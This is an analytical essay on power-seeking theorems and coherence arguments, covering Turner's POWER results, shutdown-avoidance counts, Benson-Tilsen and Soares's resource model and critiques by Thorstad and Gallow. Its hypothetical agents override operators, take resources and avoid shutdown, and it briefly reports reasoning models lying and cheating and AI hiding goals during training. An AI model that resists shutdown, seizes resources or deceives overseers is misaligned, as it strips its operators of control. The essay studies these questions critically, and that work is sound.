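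Physical limits rule out policies that respond arbitrarily to each possible history, because such a policy would need a lookup table larger than the universe, as one commenter observed. They don't rule out the twitching robot, because its policy is very simple.

Brangus (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, concedes that every object perfectly maximizes the function that gives 1 to whatever its behavior actually causes. But he argues that when it is a good idea to model an agent as a maximizer, its behavior will seem goal-directed, at least to the modeler. This is a helpful test, even if it doesn't settle what goal-directedness is. Nobody can write down Shah's function without already knowing the policy, so it predicts nothing new, but the original utilities for S, A, B and C predict that the agent will stop if command a becomes unreliable enough.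 When someone says that an AI system maximizes utility, we should ask for a function that they could have written down before watching the system.

### Future states and other preferences

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes (2021) describes the useful functions as preferences about future states. An agent with such preferences compares two courses of action by what the world is like after they are finished, usually long after. He contrasts these with all other preferences, which can also depend on what happens during the course of action.

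Byrnes returns to Yudkowsky's diner, who pays to go around a circle of pizza toppings. The diner has wasted money if they wanted a particular pizza. But if they don't care about pizza and enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, they have bought entertainment for a few pennies. Likewise, the agent that pays to trade around a circle of tickets has wasted its coins if it cares only about the coins and which ticket it ends up with, but not if it likes trading. So we must assume what an agent cares about before a money pump can show that it is incoherent.

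An agent can have both kinds of preference, as people do. Byrnes sketches an AI system that scores each plan on whether there will eventually be lots of paperclips and on whether humans will remain in control, then combines the two scores. The second test covers the whole period, so a ranking of final states can't capture it. If the test only required that humans *end up* in control, the system could pass it by taking power now and handing it back later.

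The agent that loses 2 units of utility for overriding its operator already has mixed preferences, because the penalty depends on how the agent reaches State A, not on State A itself. Such a preference protects the operator only when the penalty outweighs what the agent would gain by overriding.

Byrnes calls it an open question how a system would learn a concept like "humans remain in control" and what would happen in situations where the concept no longer clearly applies. He also concedes that a system that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one with scruples. He expects powerful AI to have preferences about the distant future, and disputes only the claim that it must have no other preferences.

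Byrnes originally called the contrasting category "preferences over trajectories", or preferences about whole histories. A commenter objected that, according to Turner's results, such preferences could produce even more power-seeking than preferences about states. Byrnes changed the label, but the objection is still a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI safer by giving it goals about histories. It matters a great deal whether the histories include the agent's own actions.

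### Turner's three kinds of goal

Alex Turner, the lead author of the optimal-policy theorems, compared the possibilities in a deterministic environment made of pixels. The agent looks at a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control of the image. Turner asked how many goals favor each opening move. He counted goals by reshuffling utilities among outcomes, just as an orbit reshuffles rewards among states.

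The first case assigns utilities to observation histories, which are complete records of what the agent saw. In a 100 by 100 pixel image, an agent that stays alive has 10,000 choices at each of the remaining 49 steps, which gives 10^196 possible histories, while an agent that dies has only one. For any utility function, at least 10^196 out of every 10^196 + 1 reshuffled versions make flipping pixel 2 at least as good as flipping pixel 1. Even if flipping pixel 1 limited the agent to two pixels from then on instead of killing it, the ratio in favor of pixel 2 would exceed 10^180 to 1.

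If the agent instead has a reward function over states and maximizes its average reward over time, and the last image becomes permanent, then the order in which it saw the earlier images no longer matters. For an image of 2 by 2 pixels, where the corresponding fraction for observation histories is about 10^29/(10^29 + 1), Turner puts the fraction at 16/17, because there are 16 possible final images for the living agent and one for the dead agent. But the living agent can reach only 8 of the 16, because flipping exactly one pixel per step fixes whether the final number of black pixels is odd or even. The fraction should therefore be 8/9, which makes the contrast with observation histories slightly larger.

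Finally, the utilities can belong to action-observation histories, which also record what the agent did. The dead agent can still choose pixels to flip, and different choices now produce different histories even though the agent sees the same thing. Each opening therefore leads to the same number of histories. If we pair every history that starts with pixel 1 with one that starts with pixel 2 and swap their utilities, each version of the goal that strictly favors one opening becomes a version that strictly favors the other. The tendency to stay alive therefore disappears. Turner concludes that optimal behavior for such goals will tend to look like random twitching.

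The running example shows the same change with smaller numbers. Take an agent so far-sighted that a step of delay makes no difference to it. If its utilities belong to final outcomes, three quarters of the ways of assigning them favor continuing, as before. If its utilities belong to action histories, there are six of them:

- stop and then a, b or c
- continue and then a, b or c

There are 720 ways to assign the numbers 1 to 6 to these histories. In 360 of them, the highest number goes to a history that begins with stopping, and in the other 360 it goes to one that begins with continuing.

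Observation histories give three quarters again, because each final state in the example has only one route to it. Observation histories would differ from final outcomes if the agent issued two commands after continuing instead of one, and each moved it to A, B or C. It could then see nine sequences of states, such as A followed by B, but it could still end up in only three states.

| What the utilities belong to | Pixels, 2 by 2: share favoring pixel 2 over pixel 1 | Running example: share favoring continuing | With two commands |
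|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 16/17 (8/9 on the strict count) | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Observation histories | about 10^29/(10^29 + 1) | 3/4 | 9/10 |
| Action-observation histories | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Turner labels the strength of convergence "moderate" for final states, "strong" for observation histories and "nonexistent" for action-observation histories. He suggests that a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than a random reward function, if the agent can optimize either.

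The even split in the bottom row depends on the modeling assumption that a stopped agent keeps issuing commands, but a real system that has shut down issues none. If we remove those commands from the running example, stopping leads to one action history and continuing leads to three, so the share favoring continuing returns to three quarters. We therefore can't assume that an AI system is safe from this tendency just because it cares about its own actions. The tendency disappears when the system cares, in an arbitrary way, about actions that have no effect.

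A description of states can hide the same choice. In a forum discussion, one reader asked Turner to imagine an environment that keeps a log of every action. In the running example, such a log splits S into three states, with "a", "b" or "c" in the log. Each side then has three final states, so the split is even although the utilities still belong to states. The reader found it absurd that adding a small log to the world could remove instrumental convergence. Turner replied that the log is peculiar because it keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent has been blown up, which an ordinary security camera could not do. He added that the original goals, which ignore the log, favor survival as much as they did before. When someone claims that an agent has goals about states, it therefore helps to ask which differences between states the agent ignores.

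An experiment with chess programs shows that goals about later states can produce this tendency even when the goals are meaningless. Beal and Smith gave a chess program an evaluation function that scored positions at random. With this function, a program that looks only at the positions right after its own move plays at random. But versions that searched more moves ahead consistently beat versions that searched fewer. The deeper versions won because they tended to choose moves that left their pieces with more legal moves later, which is useful in real chess. They favored these moves because a branch with more final positions is more likely to contain an extreme score.

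Turner has since become much more critical of the pixel analysis. In a note added in 2023, he stood by its narrow technical claims but called it practically irrelevant to alignment, because a reward function is a tool for updating a system during training and shouldn't be confused with the system's goal. The comparison is still mathematically correct for utility functions, but it doesn't show which kind of goal a trained system has.

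### Evidence that an agent cares about outcomes

Yudkowsky thinks Shah's objection misses the point because training will determine what a system's goals are about. If developers grade a system on later outcomes, strategies that go in circles will get poor grades. A system could in theory strongly prefer histories full of circular trades, but training would eliminate that preference along with the behavior.

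This is a good argument, but its evidence comes from training. One of Shah's defenders divided the case for concern into two claims. The first is that the agent has goals about outcomes, for some reason yet to be given. The second is that an agent with such goals will seek power if it is competent enough. Coherence arguments bear on the second claim. Yudkowsky's reply gives a reason for the first, and other reasons might also suffice, such as commercial demand for systems that get results.

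The strength of this reason depends on how much of a system's behavior comes from grading results. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes 2025) argues that large language models got most of their abilities by imitating human text, and that later training mostly selects among patterns they had already learned. Byrnes illustrates this with invented figures for a model's chance of correctly solving a difficult proof problem: 10^-50 before training, 0.1% after imitation, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Imitation produces by far the largest proportional improvement.

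Byrnes is more worried about the last stage, because it rewards success by any available means. Newer reasoning models reportedly lie and cheat more than their predecessors, which he takes as partial evidence that this stage has already had an effect. He expects the danger to grow if the stage comes to account for more of what models can do, and he thinks a future kind of AI that learned without imitation would be worse still. His view of future systems is speculative, but we can investigate how far a particular system's developers selected it for results and how far for resembling human behavior. Even heavy selection for results would not show that results are the system's only goal.

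### Resources as a measuring stick

Wentworth has a different answer to the complaint that coherence is empty. He argues that coherence theorems always rely on a resource that works like money, which he calls a measuring stick of utility. More of the resource must be better, other things equal, and amounts of it must add up. An agent then counts as preferring X to Y if it will spend some of the resource to get from Y to X. If it could have reached the same result while spending less in every possible circumstance, it has wasted some of the resource.

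Suppose a coin is worth one unit of utility to the agent with the original numbers, 4 for A, 3 for S and 2 for B. Then moving from B to S is worth one coin, moving from S to A is worth another, and moving from B to A must be worth two. If the agent nevertheless pays four coins to swap B for A, the trader can then give it S and one coin for A, and B and one coin for S. The agent has B again and is two coins poorer, because it paid four coins for the direct swap but priced the two smaller steps at only two coins in total.

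This gives coherence some content. Wentworth says that if a diner spends $3 switching toppings and ends up with the original one, either the diner has no utility function over toppings or more money isn't always better for the diner, given the same topping. The customer who enjoys tormenting the waiter is an example of the second case. If we assume that more money is always better, then a diner who spends money this way has no utility function over toppings.

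But the assumption is a problem for the coherence argument, which is supposed to show that AI systems will want resources. If the test for coherence assumes that a system wants more of some resource, passing the test can't be evidence that it does. Wentworth acknowledges this, saying that resources make a sensible measuring stick to the extent that we already accept instrumental convergence, since money and energy are useful for a very wide variety of goals.

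He uses them anyway because he thinks a system that squanders such resources probably won't be effective at steering the world, so we needn't care much whether it maximizes something else. This is a sensible way to decide which systems to study, but it is weaker support for Premise 4, because it rests on the same intuition about the usefulness of resources that the premise expresses.

We also need a way to recognize resources. Wentworth regards this as the main unsolved problem, and asks what program we could run on a simulation of an unfamiliar world to find the resources in it. A commenter raised a harder case from ordinary life, a person with no money or contacts who understands the world so well that any project they start is likely to succeed. Their power seems to come from their understanding, but it isn't obvious that we should call it a resource or how we would add it up.

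An agent can have consistent prices in coins whether it wants them as a means, like an investor, or for their own sake, like a miser. The difference matters when we predict whether the agent will accumulate coins. If it wants coins only to pay for swaps, and ten coins will cover every swap it could ever want, an eleventh coin is worth nothing to it, and coins stop measuring its preferences at that point. A miser would still want the eleventh coin, but predicting this requires an assumption about the agent's final goal, so the prediction no longer follows from the usefulness of coins for goals in general.

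### Avoiding a loss and taking a free gain

The money pumps in the running example take coins away from the agent. Accumulation means acquiring more coins, which a rule against sure losses doesn't require. Suppose the agent has ten coins and the trader offers it five more for nothing. If the agent refuses, it still has ten coins, so it has lost nothing, no matter how often the trader repeats the offer.

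Refusing is wasteful only under a stricter rule, which forbids the agent to pass up something better when it is free. Petersen's standard for agents with incomplete preferences includes a rule of this kind, with "better" defined by the agent's own preferences. So whether the refusal breaks the rule depends on what the agent wants:

- An agent that prefers more coins has made a mistake.
- An agent that cares only about ending up in A has done nothing wrong, provided it doesn't need the extra coins to get there.
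- An agent that prefers to hold exactly ten coins, perhaps because its operator set that limit, has done the only thing its preferences allow.

All three behave identically in this case, so we can't tell from their coherence which one we are looking at. Even giving coins away isn't necessarily a loss. One reviewer of Shah's essay suggested that no coherent agent would hand over unlimited money for nothing, and that this already implies some degree of goal-direction. Shah answered that he might do it if he valued the other person's happiness, or if he thought they shared his aims and would spend the money better.

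An agent that does want more coins will take them if it loses nothing by doing so, but most ways of gaining power require giving up something the agent values. Suppose an agent can get the five coins only by overriding its operator, which lowers its utility by 2. An agent that values each coin at 0.3 units would gain 1.5 from the five, so it leaves them alone. An agent that values each at 0.5 would gain 2.5, so it overrides the operator. Both agents are coherent and want more coins, so to predict which of them will seek power, we need to know how much each values coins compared with everything else it cares about.

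Treating options themselves as the resource does not avoid this problem. An agent that stops gives up access to A, B and C, but if it ranks S first, it has received exactly what it wanted and had no use for the other three. We can call it wasteful only by assuming that more options are always better, which is very close to the conclusion that the agent will seek power.

Competition could still favor agents that accumulate resources. The defender who divided the case into two parts imagined a pretend stock market run by high-school students who don't care about their fake money and only want the prices to show funny numbers. Such traders would leave many obvious opportunities for profit. Another commenter replied that the students would soon run out of money, and traders who did care about it would then set the prices. This is a reason to expect AI systems to accumulate a resource if they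 need it to keep competing. It doesn't apply to an agent that its developers fund regardless of its profits.

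## Applying the optimal-policy theorems to an environment

Extra resources are useful to an agent only if its environment lets it use them, so a proof that agents will gather resources has to describe the environment as well as the agent's goals. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presented a model that includes both before Turner and colleagues began counting reward functions.

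### A model with regions and resources

The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent chooses an action for each region at every step. Some actions use up resources, such as energy or tools, and others produce them. The agent carries out a plan that maximizes the summed utility of the regions' final states.

Their theorems concern a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that yields more resources than it uses. Suppose one is available in a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's utility. If taking it doesn't interfere with the agent's best plan, at least one optimal plan includes gathering resources there. If the extra resources also allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every optimal plan includes gathering resources there. This also holds when the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest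 difference the region's state could make to its utility.

In the running example, suppose command a costs a coin, the agent has none, and there is one in a drawer. With the original utilities, the agent's best option without the coin is to stop, which gives it a utility of 3. With the coin it can reach A, which gives it 4. If it doesn't care about the drawer, every optimal plan takes the coin. If emptying the drawer lowers its utility by 0.5, it still takes the coin, because reaching A is worth 1 more than stopping. If emptying the drawer lowers its utility by 2, it leaves the coin and stops.

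Benson-Tilsen and Soares also analyze a toy "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can destroy a bit to get a unit of energy and spend that unit to flip another bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, but weights some regions more than others. If the region where humans live has no weight, and there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, the agent destroys all or all but one of the bits in the human region. If the human region has some weight, the agent turns the bits there into 1s or destroys them, leaving at most one 0.

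They conclude that a powerful agent will trade with humans only as long as trade brings in more than taking things would. Which brings in more is an empirical question, and they support their answer with estimates. A square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the theorems plausible but unsurprising. He argues that an agent that cares nothing for humanity won't treat it well, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning because he cares little for them. He adds that designers could give the human region a large weight, and resources would then flow into it. This answers only part of the worry, since an agent in the Bit Universe that cares a lot about the human region fills it with 1s whether or not the people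 there want them. But Thorstad is right that we can't tell from the theorems which weights designers will choose.

The model also has no way of counting goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares derive results for one utility function at a time. When they write that "most" agents will have a strong incentive to gather useful resources, they are relying on a judgment about which utility functions are common.

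### How Turner and colleagues measure options

Turner and colleagues leave resources out and count reward functions instead. They begin with an MDP that has no rewards yet. For each policy they calculate a visit distribution, which gives the expected number of times the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted by γ. In the running example at γ = 0.9, the visit distributions from the starting state are:

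| Policy | Start | H | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue, then a | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue, then b | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Continue, then c | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

To calculate a policy's value, we multiply the number of visits to each state by that state's reward and add the results. With the original rewards, stopping is worth 9 × 3 = 27 and continuing to A is worth 8.1 × 4 = 32.4, the same totals as before. The table has only one row for stopping because an agent's commands after it stops don't change which states it visits.

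If we don't know the reward function, we can describe our uncertainty with a probability distribution over reward functions. The optimality probability of an action is the chance of drawing a reward function for which some optimal policy takes that action. For example, suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should continue unless S has the highest reward of the four permanent states, so continuing has an optimality probability of 3/4 and stopping has 1/4.

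POWER measures how well placed the agent is in a state, averaged over the same distribution:

```
POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]
```

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent gets starting from state s if it follows an optimal policy, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front turns the remaining total into an average reward per step, which stays bounded as γ approaches 1.

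An agent in S gets R(S) at every step, for a discounted total of R(S)/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first R(S) leaves γR(S)/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives R(S). R(S) averages 1/2, so POWER at S is 1/2. The same calculation at H gives the largest of the rewards for A, B and C. The largest of n independent random numbers between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1), so POWER at H is 3/4. Neither value depends on γ. At the starting state, where all four permanent states are still available, POWER approaches 4/5 as γ approaches 1.

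Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to an older measure called empowerment, which in a simple deterministic world depends on how many states the agent can reach in exactly n steps. In the running example, H has higher empowerment than the starting state for n = 1, because the agent can reach three states from H and only two from the start. For n = 2, the starting state has higher empowerment, by four states to three. POWER uses the agent's own discount rate, so it doesn't require choosing n.

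An action seeks POWER, compared with another action, if it leads to states with more POWER on average. Continuing seeks POWER compared with stopping, since it leads to POWER of 3/4 rather than 1/2. But this result depends on the distribution over rewards. If we are certain that the rewards are 4 for S, 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, then POWER is 4 at S and 3 at H. As Thorstad points out, an agent that regards shutdown as best can seek power in this sense by shutting itself down.

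### What "most" means, and how swapping proves it

Turner and colleagues compare all the members of an orbit so that their conclusion doesn't depend on one choice of distribution. Reshuffling the rewards 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 among the six states of the running example gives 360 different reward functions. If the agent maximizes average reward, continuing is optimal for 270 of these and stopping is optimal for 90. If we keep the two zeros at H and the starting state, as before, the figures are 18 and 6.

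In the theorems, "most" has a weaker meaning than in everyday use. "Continuing beats stopping for most reward functions" holds if, in every orbit, continuing is strictly better for at least as many members as stopping is. Ties count for neither side, and an even split satisfies the definition. The definition also applies to orbits of probability distributions, whose members differ in which states receive which rewards.

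The proof uses a swap. Take any of the six reward functions that favor stopping and exchange the rewards of S and A. A now has the top reward, so the new function favors continuing. Different functions always remain different after the same exchange, so there must be at least as many functions that favor continuing as there are that favor stopping. In this example we can also exchange S with B, or S with C. The table lists the rewards of S, A, B and C in that order:

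| Favors stopping | Exchange S and A | Exchange S and B | Exchange S and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 4, 3, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4, 2, 1, 3 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

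The last three columns contain all 18 functions that favor continuing, each exactly once. A single exchange proves only that at least as many functions favor continuing as favor stopping, while all three exchanges together give the ratio of three to one. The main 2021 theorems guarantee only the weaker result. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, adds versions that give proportions.

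### The theorems, from strict conditions to looser ones

For a swap to work in general, the smaller set of options must match part of the larger set. Turner and colleagues say that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one if exchanging some states in pairs turns every visit distribution in the smaller set into one in the larger set. They can ignore any visit distribution in the smaller set that is never the unique best choice, such as alternating between two states when the agent could stay in the better one.

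Under **Proposition 6.6**, if the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions, at every discount rate. In the paper's illustration, the agent can enter one of two rooms. It can stay in either of two states in the right-hand room but in only one of the two in the left-hand room, so the options on the right contain a copy of those on the left. With random rewards between 0 and 1, a state on the right has POWER of 2/3, while the corresponding state on the left has about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

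This proposition doesn't apply to H and S, even though we have just calculated that H has more POWER. An agent that starts in S only ever visits S, while an agent that starts in H visits H once and then another state. Exchanging states can't turn a visit distribution containing one state into one containing two. If the agent could also stay in H forever, exchanging S and H would give the match that the proposition requires.

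**Proposition 6.9** similarly compares two actions. The more open action leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions if the agent can't return to the fork after taking the other action. It is also optimal at least as often if the agent can reach the states beyond the fork only by taking one of the two actions there. Both results hold at every γ.

The running example fails this condition too, because stopping gets the agent to a permanent state in one step and continuing takes two. That difference matters, since the original rewards make stopping optimal at γ = 0.5. Suppose stopping also took two steps, with the agent passing through a waiting state W before reaching S. Swapping W with H and S with A would then turn the visit distribution for stopping into the one for continuing and issuing a. So at every γ, at least as many reshuffled reward functions would favor continuing as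 stopping.

**Theorem 6.13** concerns only average reward over the long run, so the steps don't need to match. Turner and colleagues replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. The running example has four of these from its start, each with all of the time in one of S, A, B or C. If one set of these distributions contains a copy of another, and neither set shares a state with any of the remaining distributions that could be uniquely best, then at least as many reshuffled reward functions favor ending up in the larger set as in the smaller. Here the larger set consists of the distributions for A, B and C, the smaller contains only the one for S, and no others remain. Proposition 6.12 uses the same distributions to compare the POWER of two states at γ = 1, and it does cover H and S.

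**Corollary 6.14** applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent can stay forever. If there is another such state, at least as many reshuffled reward functions favor ending up elsewhere as favor ending up in the first state. If there are at least three such states, a strict majority of the reward functions in some orbits favor ending up elsewhere.

The corollary applies to shutdown just as it does to any other state where the agent can remain. In the running example, 18 of the 24 reward functions favor not ending up in A, and the same is true of B and C. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle at the center of a room. It will tend not to stay at that exact spot, but it may well pass through. Because a robot can't leave shutdown once it enters, if it tends not to end up there, it also tends not to enter.

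### Pac-Man and the vase

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to a position in the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but not the score. A ghost is about to catch the player. Going left leads to death and a permanent "game over" screen that shows where everything was at that moment. The other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns available. Under average reward, most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to go left, although most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

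This result is about the next move. The "game over" screen shows the final positions, so dying later in another part of the maze leads to a different permanent state, which counts as one of the alternatives to dying now. An agent could therefore avoid the ghost because it prefers a different "game over" screen. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a sequel that extends the theorems to agents that don't optimize, describes the result as staying alive for at least one time step.

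A similar gap caused confusion about another of the paper's examples, a robot in a room with a vase. The paper suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because breaking it would reduce the available options. In a forum discussion, a critic objected that for every reward function that favors an intact vase, there is a reshuffled one that favors a broken vase. Turner replied that the claim was only about breaking it immediately.

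Suppose the robot passes the vase twice, can break it either time, and maximizes average reward. If the robot prefers the vase intact, it must leave the vase alone now. If it prefers the vase broken, breaking it now and breaking it on the second pass are equally good. No reward function strictly favors breaking the vase now, so the claim about the next move is correct. But half of the reward functions still lead to a broken vase.

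### Checking a new environment

The same critic complained that readers had to work through about 20 definitions to find out which environments the theorems cover. Turner agreed that the explanation needed to be clearer and offered a rule for average reward, which is to compare the long-run patterns available in each direction at a fork. If the patterns in one direction correspond to some of those in the other, but no pattern is available in both, the direction with more patterns tends to be optimal and to have more POWER.

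Anyone who wants to apply the theorems to a particular system can ask these questions:

1. Is there a finite list of states, and does the agent always know which one it is in? Most real tasks hide part of the state. If the agent in the running example doesn't know whether someone has switched the wires for a and c, the theorems don't cover it.
2. Does reward depend only on the current state? An agent that also cares about which commands it issued needs a different model, and the tendency to avoid shutdown may disappear.
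3. Does the agent maximize average reward over the long run? If it doesn't, the two branches have to match step by step, as they do after we add W.
4. Can we pair each long-run pattern in the smaller branch with a different one in the larger branch by exchanging states? The shares of time have to be exactly the same.
5. Does taking one branch rule out the long-run patterns in the other?

Regular layouts make the fourth condition easier to meet. If a robot can move freely around three similar rooms, the patterns in each room match those in the others. A corridor that leads permanently to two of the rooms therefore offers a copy of the patterns available through a door that leads permanently to the third.

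Even if the answer to all five questions is yes, the result still depends on the choice of states. Suppose the agent's designers replace S with five permanent sleep modes, and the agent chooses one of them when it stops. There are now eight permanent states, and five eighths of the reshuffled reward functions make stopping optimal. Thorstad makes this objection with an example he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems make entering it optimal for most reward functions.

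Thorstad sees a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally, we cannot predict its behavior by counting states, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown. The second possibility seems much more likely. To rely on the count for a real system, we therefore need a reason to think the system could value the states we list very differently from one another.

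### Chance, cycles and reversible actions

The critic's most serious objection was that the theorems rarely apply when chance plays a large role. Suppose one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random. The player can still be certain of reaching a particular "game over" screen by dying immediately, but a player who stays alive can't be certain of reaching any particular screen later. The long-run pattern for immediate death therefore puts all of the player's time in one state. No pattern available by staying alive does this, so none matches it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that irregular randomness can make the matching condition hard to meet.

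The running example shows that this can change the answer. Suppose each command works half the time and otherwise takes the agent to one of the other two states with equal chance. With the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1, stopping is now optimal for 12 of the 24 reward functions. With the rewards 10, 9, 8 and 1, it is optimal for 18. For example, if S has 8, the best command aims for 10 and is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.5 on average, which is less than the certain 8 from stopping. Stopping does better here because the agent can reliably reach S but can't reliably choose among the other three states.

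Cycles can also prevent a match. Suppose that a standby light blinks after shutdown, so the agent alternates forever between two states, light on and light off, and spends half its time in each. Continuing offers no pattern of that form, so the theorems don't apply, but their conclusion still holds in this case. If we assign the rewards 1 to 5 to the two light states and A, B and C in every possible way, 96 of the 120 assignments favor continuing, 12 favor stopping and 12 are ties. The theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so when an environment fails one of them, we have to count the assignments directly.

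Reversible actions cause a different problem. If the agent could return from H to the starting state, continuing would no longer rule out S, so Turner's rule for forks would not apply. Corollary 6.14 would still apply to S, because the agent still couldn't leave it. The shutdown result is therefore more robust than a general claim that agents will choose whichever action leaves them more options.

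Another of their results shows that reversible moves change a patient agent's POWER very little. If two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. If such an agent can pick up a coin and put it back at any time, it gains almost no POWER by picking it up now.

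### When seeking POWER is a detour

Optimal agents do not always seek POWER, even though POWER is an average of what optimal agents achieve. Turner and colleagues show this with a small environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with POWER of 2/3. The action leading to the higher-POWER state is optimal for only one third of reward functions.

A one-way street with three parking spaces gives the same numbers. A car can enter at the first or second space, and it can stay in any space or move on to the next. If it enters at the first, it can stay in any of the three spaces, so POWER is 3/4 as γ approaches 1. If it enters at the second, it can stay in either of two, so POWER is 2/3. But in two thirds of cases the best space is the second or third, and entering at the first only delays reaching it. Having more choices is better on average if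 the driver doesn't yet know which space is best, but an optimal policy already takes the reward function into account, so it gives up choices that wouldn't increase reward.

The critic used a longer street of this kind as a counterexample to the paper's main claim. At most points along it, driving on is optimal for most reward functions, even though staying put would preserve more POWER. Turner answered that for most reward functions it is still optimal to end up somewhere other than the last space, as the theorem implies, and that the rule for forks doesn't apply because the spaces reachable after driving on are also reachable after waiting. He agreed that the example shows the optimal action can differ from the one that seeks POWER. So even in an environment where we can calculate POWER exactly, we have to check separately that the action with more POWER tends to be optimal.

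### From keeping options to taking resources

All these results concern one agent's own options. They don't cover the conjecture about gathering resources at the expense of other agents, and Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

Thorstad considers two ways of getting from the theorems to the conjecture. The first is that an agent might take resources to widen its options and stop humans from narrowing them. He replies, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering humans may also close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The second is that the agent seeks POWER, which sounds like control over others. But more POWER only means being better placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to save the whales.

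We can see what a proof would have to establish by adding an operator's coin to the running example and leaving out S. The agent first decides whether to take the coin, which it can't give back. If it leaves the coin, it can end up in A, B or C with the operator still holding the coin. If it takes the coin, it can end up in A, B or C holding the coin itself, or spend it to reach a new state, E. Taking the coin allows four final states and leaving it allows three, so under average reward 4/7 of the reshuffled reward functions favor taking it. If the coin opened up ten new states instead of one, the share would be 13/16.

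These shares assume that reward can depend on who holds the coin. If it can't, taking the coin is strictly better only when E has the highest of the four rewards, which is true for a quarter of reward functions, and otherwise the two choices are equally good. The shares also change if the operator responds to the theft by switching the agent off. Taking the coin then leads only to S, and leaving it alone is better for three quarters of the reward functions.

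## Moving from most possible goals to one particular agent

Three quarters of the reward functions in the running example favor continuing, but this fraction is a forecast about a particular AI system only if they are all equally likely. Designers and training make some goals much more likely than others, so anyone making a forecast has to choose a probability for each goal, and different choices give different forecasts.

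### Different ways to draw a goal at random

The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line drawn across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole disk. Each method picks uniformly from its own set of possibilities, so "random" has no definite meaning until we specify the method.

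We can get three answers for the running example too. If each of the four final states is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, the agent continues with probability 3/4. If the agent is equally likely to want to be off or on, the probability is 1/2. If we split S into five sleep modes and assume each of the eight final states is equally likely to be the favorite, the probability is 3/8.

One reader of the post replied that the method of drawing a goal hardly matters, because friendly goals take up a tiny part of almost any space of goals unless we build very specific information into the draw. The post's author answered that only a vanishing share of the DNA that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence. Belrose and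 Pope argue that it provides none in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), which concerns AI systems that hide their goals during training.

The weaker position seems right. If we knew nothing about how a system was made, a lopsided count of possible goals would be a reason not to assume that it will accept shutdown. Information about how developers made it should then greatly raise or lower our estimate of how likely it is to accept shutdown.

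### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, chooses a distribution explicitly and works out what follows. He represents an agent's desires by a score for each way the world could turn out, with higher scores for outcomes that satisfy the agent better. He grants, for the sake of argument, that without careful design these scores are like a random draw, and he makes three assumptions about the draw:

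- Every outcome has the same expected score.
- A score is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it.
- Learning the scores of some outcomes tells us nothing about the scores of others.

Gallow also lets the agent care about how it reaches a result. An agent that most wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to take time off to seize resources, and he thinks we shouldn't rule that out in advance.

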